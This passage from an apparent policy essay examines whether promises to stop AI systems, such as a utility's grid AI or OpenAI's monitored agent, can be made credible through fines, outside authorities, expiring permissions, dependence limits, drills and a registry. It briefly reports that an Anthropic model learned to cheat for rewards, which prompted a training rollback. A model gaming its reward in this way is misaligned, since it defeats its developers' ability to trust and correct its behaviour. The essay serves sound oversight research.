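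Anthropic has paused work too, though no promise required it. Perez reports that the company undid part of a model's training in February 2026 after finding that the model had learned to cheat for rewards, and froze some of its training environments in April. It disclosed both delays only at the end of August. Such pauses may be fairly common, but outsiders can't count them in the company's favor if they don't hear about them. All of these pauses affected research, and none took a service away from a customer who depended on it.

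Two of OpenAI's new procedures apply to systems in operation. When its internal monitoring detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing is therefore the default when staff are undecided, and nobody has to argue for it while costs mount.

An automatic monitor can pause Astra in the middle of a customer's task. In ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex, it may ask the user to review the action before continuing. If another company's software is using Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes happen to legitimate work, including long-running agent tasks. An automatic mechanism like this makes a stop far more believable than a promise in a policy document. But a utility running a process through the programming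 interface would be stopped suddenly, with no handover, so it would need a fallback ready at any moment.

### How to make a promise believable

#### Penalties

A fine for refusing to stop can force stops that cost more than they save. In the utility's case, each stop that the fine enforces costs $2 million and prevents an expected loss of $830,000. The regulator would be causing harm now to protect its credibility later, and it would probably come under pressure to make an exception.

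Penalizing a missing fallback avoids this, because a regulator can act when nothing is wrong, as one did with Wells Fargo. In the table above, a fine of slightly more than $570,000 a year for having no working fallback would be enough. Once the fallback is in place, the utility wants to stop at a doubtful alarm anyway. The regulator would still have to test the fallback, because a utility could document one that barely works.

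Under California's SB 53, a large AI developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for violating its own published safety framework. The penalty gives developers a reason to keep their voluntary promises, but also to make them vague.

#### An outside authority

Governments can be tempted to let prices rise for a short-term economic boost, which is a form of time inconsistency, so many countries give control of interest rates to an independent central bank. Similarly, an authority that doesn't share in an AI's profits could find it easier to order that the system be stopped. OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 at the US government's request, although it objected and the arrangement was voluntary.

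Outside authorities face pressure too. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Department of the Interior suspended deepwater drilling for six months. Perez describes how a court blocked the suspension, partly because the order treated every rig as equally dangerous. The department persisted, replacing the order with another that had the same effect, but rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An authority that had to black out a city would face much stronger opposition. The US aviation regulator was also slow to act, and was the last major one to ground the 737 MAX.

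The authority also needs its own evidence, because the companies still design most of the tests of their models and interpret the results. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees and the right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to this, but by contract, which gives neither the evaluators nor a regulator legal power to stop anything.

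#### Permission that expires

Perez describes proposals for AI processors that work only while somebody keeps renewing their authorization. A plant could apply the same idea to an AI's permission to send commands. The permission might expire after three months unless the plant passes a handover test. The operator would then have to justify continuing, whereas normally somebody has to justify a stop.

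Expiry should start a planned handover at a quiet time, because cutting off the AI at midnight on a fixed date could cause harm. An attacker might also try to block the renewal to force a stop. If the test shows that the fallback doesn't work, letting the permission expire is dangerous, so a regulator would probably renew it. To avoid that choice, the plant could give the AI a separate permission for each task and let one expire at a time, starting with the tasks that staff can easily take over.

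#### Limits on dependence

A limit on dependence, like a ban on building in a flood plain, prevents the situation in which breaking the promise makes sense. A regulator could require the utility to keep the cost of a stop below $830,000, the point at which stopping for a doubtful alarm no longer pays. If the utility reached that limit, it would have to hold more reserve, train more staff or give the AI less to do while there was no emergency.

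The limit requires the utility to give up some of the AI's savings every year to prepare for a stop that may never happen. It also depends on estimates of p and L, which could be badly wrong. As shown earlier, a large enough possible loss would justify even the $2 million stop, making a limit of $830,000 needlessly strict. But a regulator can check the cost of a stop in a drill and enforce the limit without ordering a harmful stop.

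#### Rehearsed stops and published plans

The drills described earlier measure ability, but they can also test willingness if the order comes from outside. A regulator could call the control room on an unannounced day within an agreed month and ask for a handover. If the operator keeps finding reasons to postpone, that is evidence of unwillingness. A successful drill is weaker evidence of willingness, since everyone knows that the AI is working properly and can be brought back if something goes wrong.

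An operator could publish a stop plan so that customers and regulators know what to expect. The plan should state the conditions for a stop, who decides whether they apply, what service continues without the AI, and how much notice the operator will give before changing the plan. The operator could leave out details that would help an attacker and give them to the regulator in a confidential version.

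The plan also has to define what counts as stopped. Perez gives the example of Apple, which a court ordered to let app developers link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases, and the court held it in contempt. A plant could similarly take away its AI's control of the valves but tell operators to enter every recommendation the AI makes. A plan that requires the plant to run without the AI's output would rule this out.

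### What would settle the question

Nobody keeps a record of promises to stop AI systems and whether they were kept. An independent registry could record each promise and its exact conditions when a company or operator makes it, then add any later changes. When the conditions seemed to have been met, outside reviewers would judge whether they had, whether the system stopped, how long that took and how much the stop cost. The registry would need to include quiet stops, such as Anthropic's two delays, or it would make companies look less reliable than they are.

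The most informative comparison would be between how often companies keep their promises when a stop is cheap and when it is expensive. If those rates were 90% and 50%, researchers would need about 20 cases of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The public record contains only a handful of clear cases, and stopping was cheap in nearly all of them, so a registry might need years to collect enough.

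Researchers could get an answer sooner with a simulator. They would show experienced control-room crews the same doubtful alarm and vary only the cost of a stop and the penalty for refusing. The crews' pay would depend on the results, and some would promise beforehand to stop at every such alarm. If those crews stopped even when a stop cost $2 million, the promises would have had some effect. If they began refusing to stop at about $830,000, like the crews that had promised nothing, a regulator would do better to limit the cost of stopping than to collect promises.
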